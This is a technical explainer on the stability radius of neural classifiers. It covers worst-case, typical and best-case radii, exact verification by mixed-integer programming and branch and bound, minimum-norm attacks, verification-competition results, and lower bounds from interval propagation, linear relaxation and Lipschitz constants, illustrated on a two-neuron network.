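# Certified Robustness and the Worst-Case, Typical and Best-Case Stability Radius of Neural Classifiers

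## What a stability radius is, and which ones a classifier has

The stability radius of an object is the size of the smallest change that makes the object lose some chosen property. For a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of labels, the property is the label, so the stability radius at a given photograph is the distance the photograph can move, in pixel values, before its label changes. Interest in this distance grew when researchers found that accurate neural networks, the layered numerical functions used in modern image recognition, change their labels after changes too small for a person to notice. Random noise many times larger usually does not change the labels, and along some directions the label stays the same however far the input moves. One input therefore has several stability radii, and the value of one can be a very poor estimate of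 another. Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that proves lower limits on the smallest of them.

### The term before neural networks

*Risk Analysis 101*, a paper on decisions under uncertainty, dates the "radius of stability" as a model of local robustness to about 1960. Numerical analysts use the term for methods that solve differential equations step by step. Each method has a stability region, the set of complex values of step size times growth rate, in a simple test equation, for which the computed solution stays bounded. Spijker (1985) defined the stability radius as the largest ρ for which a disk with centre −ρ and radius ρ fits inside that region. Lóczi (2019), in *Optimal subsets in the stability regions of multistep methods*, calculated its exact value for four members of a standard family of solvers. The disk's centre moves as the disk grows, so this radius measures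 how large a disk fits inside the region, not the distance from a fixed starting point.

The sense of "stability radius" that carried over to classifiers comes from control theory. A system whose state x changes at the rate Ax, where A is a matrix, settles back to rest after a disturbance if every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. The distance from A to the nearest matrix without that property is commonly called the stability radius, according to *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (Noferini and Poloni, 2026), which cites *Stability radii of linear systems* (Hinrichsen and Pritchard, 1986) for the term.

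The eigenvalues alone do not give this distance. For example, the five-by-five matrix with −1 on the diagonal, −5, −25, −125 and −625 on the successive diagonals above it, and zeros below has all its eigenvalues at −1. They are a distance of 1 from the unstable half of the plane, but changing the bottom-left entry from 0 to 0.06 moves two of them into it.

For matrices, the true distance is easy to compute. It equals the smallest singular value of A − iωI, minimised over the real number ω. Noferini and Poloni also describe a bisection method that Byers published in 1988. Each step uses one eigenvalue calculation to determine whether a proposed distance δ is below the stability radius, then halves the search interval. Programs that verify neural networks perform the same sort of yes-or-no test on a proposed distance, but they need far more computation.

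A stability radius depends on which perturbations are allowed. *Approximating the Real Structured Stability Radius with Frobenius Norm Bounded Perturbations* (2017) defines the radius relative to a norm and to a choice between real and complex perturbations. Allowing only real perturbations can raise the radius but never lower it, because there are fewer candidates. A classifier's radius also depends on the allowed perturbations, but these change the input while the network stays fixed, whereas in control theory they change the system itself.

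### Scores, margins and adversarial examples

A classifier takes a list of numbers, x, as input. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the list has 150,528 numbers. The network computes one score per class, and the label f(x) is the class with the highest score. The margin m(x) is that score minus the highest score of any other class. As the input changes, the label changes when the difference between the original class's score and the highest score of any other class reaches 0. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label changes.

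The margin is measured in units of score, so a large margin does not necessarily mean that the boundary is far away. Multiplying every score by ten makes the margin ten times larger without moving the boundary. The eigenvalues of the five-by-five matrix are misleading in a similar way.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, defines an adversarial example at radius ε as a point x + δ that the classifier labels wrongly, where the perturbation δ has norm at most ε. The choice of norm is part of the definition. Most work uses one of two:

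- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate.

Adding 0.01 to each of the 150,528 numbers in the photograph gives a perturbation with ℓ∞ norm 0.01 but ℓ2 norm about 3.9. A radius of 0.5 therefore means something very different in each norm. Zhao adds that neither norm models human perception perfectly, but both make the adversary's power explicit.

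### The radii at one input

Fix a norm, and let u be a direction, meaning a vector of norm 1. The directional radius is the distance from the input to the first change of label along u:

r(x, u) = inf { t > 0 : f(x + t·u) ≠ f(x) }

If the label never changes along u, the directional radius is infinite. The worst-case radius is the smallest value over all directions, which is also the distance to the nearest point with a different label:

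R(x) = inf over u of r(x, u) = inf { ‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) }

This quantity has many names. Zhao writes "local robust radius". *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) lists "minimum adversarial distortion", "pointwise robustness" and "maximum safe radius" among others, and some authors write "critical ε". The "maximum safe radius" is the radius of the largest ball around x inside which every perturbation is harmless. It therefore equals the smallest directional radius, although the name may suggest the largest.

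The formulas use an infimum (inf) because the nearest point may lie exactly on the boundary and still have the old label. Noferini and Poloni prove that, for Euclidean distance to any closed set, the points with more than one nearest point in the set have total volume zero. The region where the label differs, together with its edge, is a closed set, so almost every input has exactly one nearest point in it. The ℓ2 worst-case radius of such an input is therefore the distance to a label change in one direction out of infinitely many, and it gives little information about the others.

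For the typical radius, draw the direction U at random, uniformly over all directions, and fix a fraction α:

T(x, α) = inf { t > 0 : P[ f(x + t·U) ≠ f(x) ] ≥ α }

This radius is the size of random perturbation at which a fraction α of perturbations change the label. *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* (Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a similar measure, the largest noise size at which the probability of a wrong label stays within a tolerated rate α, for noise from any stated distribution. The paper's reason is that the worst-case radius can be the same for a classifier that fails in a few directions and one that fails in half of them. Probabilistic robustness instead fixes the distribution of perturbations and requires that the label stay the same under all but a small stated fraction of them.

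When α is one half, the typical radius usually equals the median directional radius. They differ when a path leaves the region of the original label and later re-enters it, because the directional radius is the distance to the first exit, while the typical radius depends on where the perturbed input ends up.

The best-case radius is the largest directional radius at an input:

B(x) = sup over u of r(x, u)

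Writers use "best case" sometimes for this quantity and sometimes for the most robust input in a test set. The best-case radius defined by the formula is often infinite, because it only takes one direction along which the label never changes. Two otherwise very different classifiers can both have an infinite best-case radius at the same photograph. The typical radius distinguishes them better and is more useful to compare with the worst-case radius.

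### The exact radius of a linear classifier

One kind of classifier yields its worst-case radius by a formula. A two-class linear classifier computes the score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant, and reads the label off its sign. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Hölder's inequality limits that change to ‖w‖ multiplied by ‖δ‖, provided the norm on w is the dual of the norm on δ, and some δ always reaches the limit. The score therefore hits 0 at a distance of

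R(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖ (dual norm)

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ∞ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values. Suppose there are 10,000 weights, all equal to 1, and the score at x is 100. The ℓ2 norm of w is 100 and the ℓ1 norm is 10,000, so the worst-case radius is 1 in ℓ2 and 0.01 in ℓ∞. Lowering every coordinate of x by 0.01 attains both radii.

For a linear classifier in ℓ2, the distance to the boundary along a direction at angle θ to the shortest path is R(x)/cos θ when θ is below 90 degrees. At 90 degrees or more, the path never meets the boundary. Half of all directions therefore never change the label, so the best-case radius and the median directional radius are both infinite. To be finite, a typical radius has to use a fraction α below one half. In high dimension, nearly all directions are close to 90 degrees from the shortest path, so the gap between the typical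 and worst-case radius grows with the number of coordinates.

### A network with two neurons

Neural networks bend the boundary. The commonest bending element is the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with 0, so that ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A network with two inputs and two such units is enough to show all the radii at once. Let its margin be

m(x) = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

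and start from x = (0, 0), where the margin is 2. The label changes when m reaches 0.

Suppose the input moves a distance t at an angle θ to the x₁ axis. Within 45 degrees of the axis, both units are active, the terms in x₂ cancel, and the margin is 2 − 2t cos θ, which reaches 0 at t = 1/cos θ. Between 45 and 135 degrees, only the first unit is active, and the margin reaches 0 at t = 2/(cos θ + sin θ). From 135 to 180 degrees, both units stay at 0 and the margin is 2 for every t. The margin is the same at −θ as at θ.

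| Angle from the x₁ axis | Directional radius in ℓ2 |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 45° | 1.41 |
| 90° | 2 |
| 120° | 5.46 |
| 135° to 180° | infinite |

The worst-case radius is 1, at the point (1, 0). Half of all directions lie within 90 degrees of the axis, so the median directional radius is 2. A quarter of directions never change the label, and the best-case radius is infinite. The typical radius depends heavily on the fraction α. It is 1.05 for α = 10% and 2 for α = 50%, and for any α above 75% no perturbation is large enough.

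The decision boundary is a vertical segment from (1, −1) to (1, 1), with a ray from the top end to the upper left and another from the bottom end to the lower left. The region with the original label lies between the rays and is unbounded on the left. The worst-case radius is 1 in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Only the midpoint of the segment is at that distance in ℓ2, but every point of the segment is in ℓ∞, because its largest coordinate in absolute value is 1.

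### Bounds from below and above

Pencil and paper settle this network. Exact verification of larger ReLU networks is computationally hard, as Zhao notes, and in practice people often work with a bound on each side. An attack is a search for adversarial examples, and the size of the smallest one it finds is the attack radius. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to some size changes the label, and that size is the certified radius. For any input,

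certified radius ≤ worst-case radius ≤ attack radius

Suppose an attack on the two-neuron network stops at (1, 1), which gives an ℓ2 attack radius of 1.41. Each ReLU term can rise by at most √2 per unit of distance, so the margin can fall by at most 2√2 per unit. This certifies that the label cannot change within a distance of 2/(2√2) ≈ 0.71. Both figures are correct bounds, and the true radius of 1 lies between them.

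A weak certificate makes an input look less robust than it is, and a weak attack makes it look more robust. Zhao warns that a single failed attack is no evidence of robustness, since the search may be too weak or the slopes it follows may be misleading. The two-neuron network gives a misleading slope at the origin, where the attack starts. Both ReLU units receive exactly 0 there, and common software sets the ReLU slope at 0 to 0, so an attack that follows the slope does not move. A random start does not always help, because the margin is flat throughout a wedge to the left of the origin.

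Wang and colleagues attach to the upper bound the condition that every perturbation at least as large as the attack radius changes the label. This condition is false in general. At (−5, 0), for example, the two-neuron network still has its original margin of 2. An attack radius of 1.41 means only that some perturbation of that size changes the label.

### One input or many

Each of these radii is defined for a single input, so a test set of a thousand photographs has a thousand worst-case radii. The terms for summarizing them are easily confused with the terms for directions. Giraudon and colleagues call the smallest worst-case radius in the dataset "worst-case robustness" and the average "mean-case robustness". Each photograph's radius is still measured in the direction an adversary would choose, so the average doesn't estimate how much random noise the classifier tolerates.

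The smallest radius and the mean radius also depend on which photographs are in the test set. Removing one hard photograph can change the smallest radius, and even a good classifier will have a low mean radius on a set with many borderline cases, since every decision boundary has some inputs right beside it.

The mean radius over a test set can also depend on the convention used. Giraudon and colleagues measure the distance to the first wrong label, so the radius is 0 at any input the classifier already gets wrong. Zhao measures the distance to the first change from the predicted label, which is normally positive even at those inputs. The two conventions agree on correctly classified inputs.

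Many reports count the inputs whose certified radius meets a threshold instead of giving the mean radius. The usual measure is certified accuracy at ε, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least ε. An input can be excluded because the classifier mislabels it, because an adversarial example lies within ε of it, or because the proof was too loose to rule one out.

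## Finding the exact worst-case radius with verifiers and attacks

Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds an adversarial example within a distance ε of an input or proves that none exists. An adversarial example gives an upper bound on the worst-case radius and a proof gives a lower bound, so running the verifier at several values of ε narrows the range that contains the radius. An attack takes much less computation, but it gives only an upper bound.

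In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) built a complete verifier by translating the question into a mixed-integer program, a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers for such programs already existed, so most of the work was in the translation.

### The question as a mixed-integer program

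Much of a ReLU network is linear, since each neuron starts by computing a weighted sum. The ℓ∞ ball is also defined by linear constraints, −ε ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ ε for each pixel i of the perturbed input x′, while an ℓ2 ball needs a quadratic constraint. Tjeng and colleagues also keep each pixel within its valid range, for example 0 to 1. This restriction can raise the worst-case radius but never lower it.

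The ReLUs are the difficult part. Let z be the number entering a ReLU and y the number leaving it, and suppose that z stays between l and u for every input in the ball. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and y = z. If u is at most 0, the neuron is always off and y = 0. Neither case needs anything beyond a linear equation. Otherwise the neuron is undecided, and the program gets a new variable a, which must be 0 or 1, with four constraints:

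y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal z. When a = 0, the first and third force y to be 0. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. A last constraint requires some other class to score higher than the original class. Any solution that satisfies all the constraints is an adversarial example, and if there is no solution, the label cannot change within ε.

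With k undecided neurons there are 2ᵏ ways to set the binary variables, or about 10³⁰ when k = 100. It is therefore worth tightening the limits l and u before the search starts, because a tighter limit can turn an undecided neuron into a decided one. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough limits by adding up the extreme values of each term, then solve a linear program for better limits only where a neuron is still undecided.

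They measured how much the limits matter on a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, at ε = 0.1. The search examined 1.9 subproblems per image on average and took 0.08 seconds when they computed limits for the ball around each image, compared with 650 subproblems and 56 seconds when they computed limits for all valid images.

### Branch and bound

The solver starts by letting every a take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is a linear program, which is quick to solve. It allows everything the network can do and some things it can't, so its lowest margin is never above the true lowest margin. If the relaxed problem's lowest margin is positive, the proof is complete.

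If not, the solver picks an undecided neuron and splits the problem in two, with the neuron on in one half and off in the other. It drops a subproblem once its relaxed margin is positive, and keeps splitting the rest. It also runs candidate points through the real network, and stops if one changes the label. The procedure must end because nothing is left to relax once every neuron has a fixed state. Many current verifiers follow the same scheme but replace the linear programs with bound propagation, a faster and usually looser way of bounding the margin.

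The two-neuron network from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand. Its margin is 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the starting point is (0, 0). For ε = 0.9 in the ℓ∞ norm, both ReLU inputs range from −1.8 to 1.8, so both neurons are undecided.

| Subproblem | Lowest relaxed margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Neither neuron fixed | −0.7 | Split on the first neuron |
| First off | 0.2 | None, proof complete |
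| First on | −0.7 | Split on the second neuron |
| First on, second on | 0.2 | None, proof complete |
| First on, second off | 0.2 | None, proof complete |

Solving five linear programs proves that no adversarial example lies within 0.9 of the input. For general ε, the entries of −0.7 become 2 − 3ε and the entries of 0.2 become 2 − 2ε, so the proof works only for ε below 2/3 without splitting, but for every ε below 1 with splitting on the signs of both neurons. At ε = 1.1, the relaxed program can return the candidate (1.1, 0), where the real network has a margin of −0.2, so the search ends immediately with an adversarial example. The same happens at any ε above 1, so the exact ℓ∞ radius is 1.

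### What NP-completeness implies

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within ε is NP-complete, a result that *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) credits to Katz and colleagues. This means that a "yes" can be checked quickly by running the network on the adversarial example, and that every problem with quickly checkable answers can be rewritten as a question about some ReLU network. A verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks would therefore be fast on all those problems, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

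The rewriting is easiest to see for 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part clauses. If true is 1 and false is 0, the clause "A or C or not B" fails only when A and C are 0 and B is 1. The neuron ReLU(B − A − C) outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. A network with one such neuron per clause, plus a few that reject inputs other than 0 and 1, has exactly the formula's solutions as its adversarial examples.

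*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built on this idea, with 100 random formulas of up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas have no solution. Four of the thirteen tools in the competition settled all 100, although trying every assignment for a single 100-variable formula would take about 10³⁰ steps. Unless P = NP, NP-completeness rules out a method that is fast on every network, but a particular trained network may still be easy to verify. In practice, the difficulty depends mostly on how many neurons stay undecided and how loose the relaxed margins are.

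An adversarial example is evidence in itself, but a "no" answer rests on a search tree that may have millions of branches, and a user normally has to trust the program that built it. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal for the competition of producing proofs that a separate program could check.

### From yes-or-no answers to a radius

An adversarial example within distance ε also lies within every larger distance. As ε grows, the answer to "is there an adversarial example within ε?" therefore switches from "no" to "yes" exactly once, at the worst-case radius, which a binary search can find. Tjeng and colleagues point this out and also give a version of their program that minimises the distance directly. Bosman and colleagues preferred the repeated queries of binary search because these work with any verifier.

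In ordinary binary search, each query takes an unknown amount of time, and one slow query delays all the later ones. Bosman and colleagues use k-binary search, which runs k queries at once and divides the remaining range into k + 1 equal parts. For example, if k = 2 and the range is 0 to 0.4, the queries test radii of about 0.13 and 0.27. If the query at 0.13 finds an adversarial example, or the query at 0.27 proves there is none within its radius, the other query is unnecessary and the search stops it. If the query at 0.13 proves there is none, the query at 0.27 keeps running and the search starts a new one in the remaining range.

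When a verifier times out at a given ε, it has not determined whether that ε is safe. Suppose a verifier proves ε = 0.003 safe, times out at 0.005 and 0.007, and finds an adversarial example at 0.009. The worst-case radius is then somewhere between 0.003 and 0.009. Bosman and colleagues record 0.003, which is a certified radius rather than an estimate of the true one, so time-outs make a network look less robust than it is. Time-outs also tend to occur close to the worst-case radius, where the margin is near zero and both proofs and adversarial examples are hardest to find.

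### The cost for small digit classifiers

Bosman and colleagues ran this search on 12 ordinary, fully connected MNIST networks. They used the first 100 training and first 100 test images, excluding the images each network misclassified, which left 2,301 network-image pairs. The search covered 200 values of ε in ℓ∞, from 0.001 to 0.399. Each query ran on one processor core with a one-hour limit.

The averages below are for the training images.

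| Queries at once (k) | Queries per image | CPU time per image | Elapsed time per image | Time-outs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 2.8 hours | 2.7 hours | 0.10 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 3.5 hours | 1.9 hours | 0.17 |
| 4 | 18.3 | 5.4 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.07 |
| 8 | 28.5 | 7.6 hours | 1.2 hours | 1.46 |
| 16 | 22.5 | 4.3 hours | 1.6 hours | 0.19 |

Binary search over 200 values should need only eight queries. The average was higher because some queries returned no answer, and one search with k = 1 took 74 queries. Running more queries at once reduced the elapsed time up to k = 8, but the queries share the machine's memory, and the elapsed time rose again at k = 16. Every k gave the same radii. At k = 2, the 1,147 training pairs alone took about 4,060 hours of processor time, or 170 days on one core.

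The search still narrowed the radius to a single step of 0.002 for all but 61 of the 2,301 pairs. For those 61 (2.7%), a time-out or lack of memory left a wider range.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them, made the exact radius harder to find. For the network with the lowest median radius of the 12, the share of test images with a missing answer next to the radius rose from 5% to 31% or 35%, depending on the attack used in training. The number of time-outs grew by a factor of 59 or more. Proofs can therefore take the most computation for the networks where people most want them.

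### CIFAR-10 and traffic signs

Bosman and colleagues then moved to CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and GTSRB, which contains images of German traffic signs. They switched to α,β-CROWN, a stronger verifier that runs on graphics processors, and kept the limit of one hour per query. They searched in steps of 1/255, which is one brightness level in an ordinary digital image.

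On CIFAR-10, the search gave no answer at any ε for 30% of the test images with an ordinary fully connected network and 62% with an adversarially trained version. It did little better on convolutional networks, failing for 19% to 22% of images after ordinary training and 47% to 60% after adversarial training.

On GTSRB, nearly every search produced some result, but the range for the radius was often wide. For one adversarially trained convolutional network, the verifier left a query next to the radius unanswered on every test image, and the average range was 0.048, or about 12 brightness levels. For the convolutional GTSRB networks, the lower end of the range was generally 0, a bound that is known without running a verifier. Bosman and colleagues excluded these networks and all the CIFAR-10 networks from further analysis.

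The experiments used only 100 test images per dataset and ran on old GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards. Faster hardware would settle some of these queries, but each further split can double the number of subproblems, so a machine ten times faster may get only three or four levels deeper into the search tree.

### Minimum-norm attacks

A minimum-norm attack looks for the closest adversarial example it can find, without a fixed ε. The usual method relies on the exact formula for linear classifiers. At the current point, the attack replaces each class score with its linear approximation, which it gets from the gradient (the list of slopes). Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, give the distance to the nearest boundary when there are more than two classes:

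distance = min over s ≠ c of (score of c − score of s) / ‖gradient of c − gradient of s‖ (dual norm)

Here c is the current class and s is any other class. The attack moves the point onto that boundary, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the label changes. It then shrinks the perturbation, for instance by projecting the original input onto the linear approximation of the boundary at the new point. Bosman and colleagues mention DeepFool, a well-known attack that uses orthogonal projections.

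On the two-neuron network, such an attack cannot start at the origin, because software gives a gradient of zero there. If an ℓ2 attack starts at (0.1, 0.3) instead, only the first neuron is on and the margin is 1.6. The nearest point on the linearised boundary is (0.9, 1.1), which is also on the real boundary, 1.42 from the origin. The linearised boundary at that point is the line x₁ + x₂ = 2, whose closest point to the origin is (1, 1), at a distance of 1.41. At (1, 1) the second neuron's input is exactly 0 and software sets the neuron's slope to 0, so the attack finds the same line again and stops.

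If the attack starts at (0.3, 0.1), both neurons are on and the linearised boundary is x₁ = 1. The first step reaches (1, 0.1), and the shrinking step reaches (1, 0), the true nearest point. The two starting points are only 0.28 apart but produce attack radii of 1.41 and 1. For this reason attacks usually use many random starts, but however many they use, the smallest radius found is not proven to be the true one. In ℓ∞, both runs happen to give the correct radius of 1.

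A single projection is sometimes provably exact. From (0.9, 0), the boundary is 0.1 away, while the nearest point where either neuron switches on or off is 0.64 away. The network is therefore linear all the way to the boundary, so the radius is exactly 0.1. Croce and colleagues prove this in general. They also trained networks to have large linear regions, and for these networks the argument gives the exact radius at up to 99% of test points, depending on the dataset. With ordinary training, the regions are too small for the argument to help much.

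### How often attacks miss

Researchers have mistaken failed attacks for evidence of robustness before. Tjeng and colleagues recall several defences that looked successful until someone designed an attack for them, which showed that the networks had been vulnerable all along.

The 2026 competition allows a more direct measurement. One entrant, SuperSimple, first runs projected gradient descent, a plain attack that follows the slope of the margin and returns to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. The attack works with a fixed set of allowed inputs, so it isn't a minimum-norm attack, but repeating it at smaller and smaller ε would make it one. According to Ladner and colleagues, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples in the main part of the competition, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, SuperSimple found all 662 counterexamples that any tool found.

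The results were very different on SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems in which the designers had hidden some counterexamples from this kind of attack. SuperSimple found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Ordinary training isn't designed to hide counterexamples, so the attack radius of an ordinary network is probably close to the true radius more often than this benchmark suggests. But we can't tell from a failed attack whether there is no counterexample or the attack missed one.

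### What complete verifiers can handle

The competition gives each tool a network, a set of allowed inputs and a time limit, on cloud machines of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN finished first in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Le and Cao (2026) note in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* that α,β-CROWN had won every year since 2021 and took less than five minutes on the vast majority of the problems it solved in 2025.

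α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Both scores are high partly because 1,080 of the problems come from the sentence classifiers, which have only 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. Without those problems, α,β-CROWN's share is 91%, and it varies greatly between benchmarks.

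| Benchmark | Networks | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Sentence classifiers, 4,000 parameters | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGGNet16 | Photograph classifier, 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | Photograph classifier, 3.6 million parameters | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photograph classifiers, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 160 of 200 |
| Challenging Certified Training | Classifiers trained to be easy to certify | 38 of 60 |
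| ViT | Small vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters | 123 of 200 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGGNet16 problems use the largest network, but some allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves few neurons undecided. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they contain multiplications and other nonlinear steps that are harder to bound than a ReLU. A different tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But the benchmark's designers removed most images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose false proofs.

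The designers of the last four benchmarks in the table also selected for difficulty, so the shares are lower than they would be on random photographs. Ladner and colleagues give results on whole test sets for the certified-training networks. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 queries, or 5%, which is enough to leave some comparisons open. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, one network had a certified accuracy of 66.0% with 6.6% of queries unsettled, and a wider version had 60.3% with 14.3% unsettled. If every unsettled image is robust, the true figures are 72.6% and 74.6%, and the wider network is better.

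All these results come from testing one ε per image. Finding an exact radius takes about a dozen queries, including the ones closest to the boundary, so a tool that settles 94% of the competition's problems will find the exact radius for a smaller share of inputs. Bosman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that verifiers did not scale to state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of parameters. The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million.

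## Proving a lower bound with relaxations and Lipschitz constants

A complete verifier gets exact answers by splitting undecided neurons, which takes most of its time. A verifier that never splits can still compute a lower bound on the margin for all inputs within ε, often in about the time the network needs to classify a few images. A positive bound proves that no input within ε changes the classification, but a bound of zero or less leaves open whether one does.

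The bound falls as ε grows, and the certified radius is the ε at which the bound reaches 0. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, found this value with a standard root-finding routine, usually in two to four steps.

### Interval bound propagation

The method that needs the least computation tracks only the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. It starts with the pixels, where pixel i ranges from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and works forwards through the layers.

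If a layer computes Wx + b and its input ranges have centres c and half-widths r, its output ranges have centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps the range [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. At the last layer, the program subtracts the highest possible score of any other class from the lowest possible score of the predicted class. According to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), the calculation takes only two forward passes through the network.

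The earlier two-neuron network has margin 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and starting point (0, 0). Within ℓ∞ distance ε of this point, both ReLU inputs range from −2ε to 2ε, so both outputs range from 0 to 2ε. The margin is therefore at least 2 − 4ε, which certifies a radius of 0.5, while the true radius is 1.

The error comes from treating the two neurons as independent. The first ReLU reaches 2ε only when x₂ = ε, and the second only when x₂ = −ε, so no input brings both to 2ε. The ranges don't record which input produced which value. In a deep network, each layer adds more error of this kind. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, acknowledge that the bound can be quite weak for general networks.

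### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation bounds each neuron with linear functions of the input, which keeps some of the information that constant bounds lose. CROWN is the best-known family of these methods and includes α,β-CROWN.

Only the undecided ReLUs, whose input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, need an approximation. The upper line for the output y joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

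y ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The graph is flat and then rises, so it never goes above this line. The lower line can be y = a·z with any slope a between 0 and 1. The α in α,β-CROWN stands for these slopes, which the program adjusts to make the final bound as high as possible.

The calculation works backwards from the margin. The program replaces each ReLU with its lower line if its weight in the margin is positive and with its upper line if the weight is negative. Doing this layer by layer leaves a linear function of the input, c·x + d, that never exceeds the margin. Its lowest value over the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀ is c·x₀ + d − ε‖c‖₁. For an ℓ2 ball, ‖c‖₂ replaces ‖c‖₁. The limits l and u come from interval arithmetic or from running the same procedure on the earlier layers.

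In the two-neuron network, l = −2ε and u = 2ε for both neurons, so the upper line is y ≤ z/2 + ε. Both ReLUs have negative weights, so both get the upper line:

m(x) ≥ 2 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 − ε − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − ε = 2 − 2ε − x₁

This time the terms in x₂ cancel, as they should. The lowest value over the ball is 2 − 3ε, which certifies a radius of 2/3. The linear program in the previous section gave the same bound before any splitting, but this method needs no solver. The remaining error comes from the gap between the ReLU and its upper line. At (ε, 0), for example, the line gives 1.5ε for each neuron, while the ReLU gives ε.

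### Margin divided by a Lipschitz constant

Another way to bound the margin is to limit how fast it can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance t never changes its output by more than L·t. A margin with constant L cannot reach 0 within a distance of m(x)/L, so this distance is a certified radius. The same L applies to every input, so once it is known, each certificate takes a single pass through the network.

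For a classifier with many classes, researchers often bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores instead of that of the margin. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these methods by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), gives the certified radius as m(x)/(√2·L) when the list has Lipschitz constant L in ℓ2. The factor of √2 arises because the top score can fall while another rises.

Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant corrects for the scale of the scores. Brau and colleagues compared two networks at one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to 0 within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The other network, which had a Lipschitz constant of 1, had a certified radius of about 0.24.

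Computing L exactly is NP-hard, as Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*. The usual substitute is an upper bound obtained by multiplying one number per layer. In ℓ2, a layer Wx + b stretches distances by at most the largest singular value of W, called its spectral norm, and a ReLU never stretches them, so L is at most the product of the spectral norms.

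On the two-neuron network, this crude bound is exact in ℓ2. Each layer has a spectral norm of √2, so the product is 2, and the margin of 2 gives a certified radius of 1. In ℓ∞, a layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. This norm is 2 for both layers, so the product is 4 and the certified radius is only 0.5. The margin's true Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞ is 2, which would certify the exact radius of 1, so the whole gap comes from multiplying the layer norms.

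Interval and linear bounds also work in ℓ2, where the ReLU inputs at the origin range from −√2·ε to √2·ε.

| Method | Certified radius in ℓ∞ | Certified radius in ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Product of layer norms | 0.5 | 1 |
| True radius | 1 | 1 |

On the same network and input, linear relaxation gives a tighter lower bound than the Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞ but a looser one in ℓ2, so a method's tightness depends on the norm as well as the network.

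The gap between the certified radius and the true distance also depends on the input. At (−5, 0), the margin is still 2 and the product certifies an ℓ2 radius of 1, but the nearest point of the decision boundary is 4.95 away. A global constant must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere, even if that slope occurs far from the input. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017), Hein and Andriushchenko proposed using only the steepest slope within a ball of radius R around the input. Their certified radius is the smaller of R and the margin divided by that slope, with R chosen to make the result as large as possible. Around (−5, 0), both neurons are off and the margin is flat up to a distance of 3.54, so the local method certifies a radius of 3.54. In their experiments on networks with one hidden layer, the local constants were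 up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

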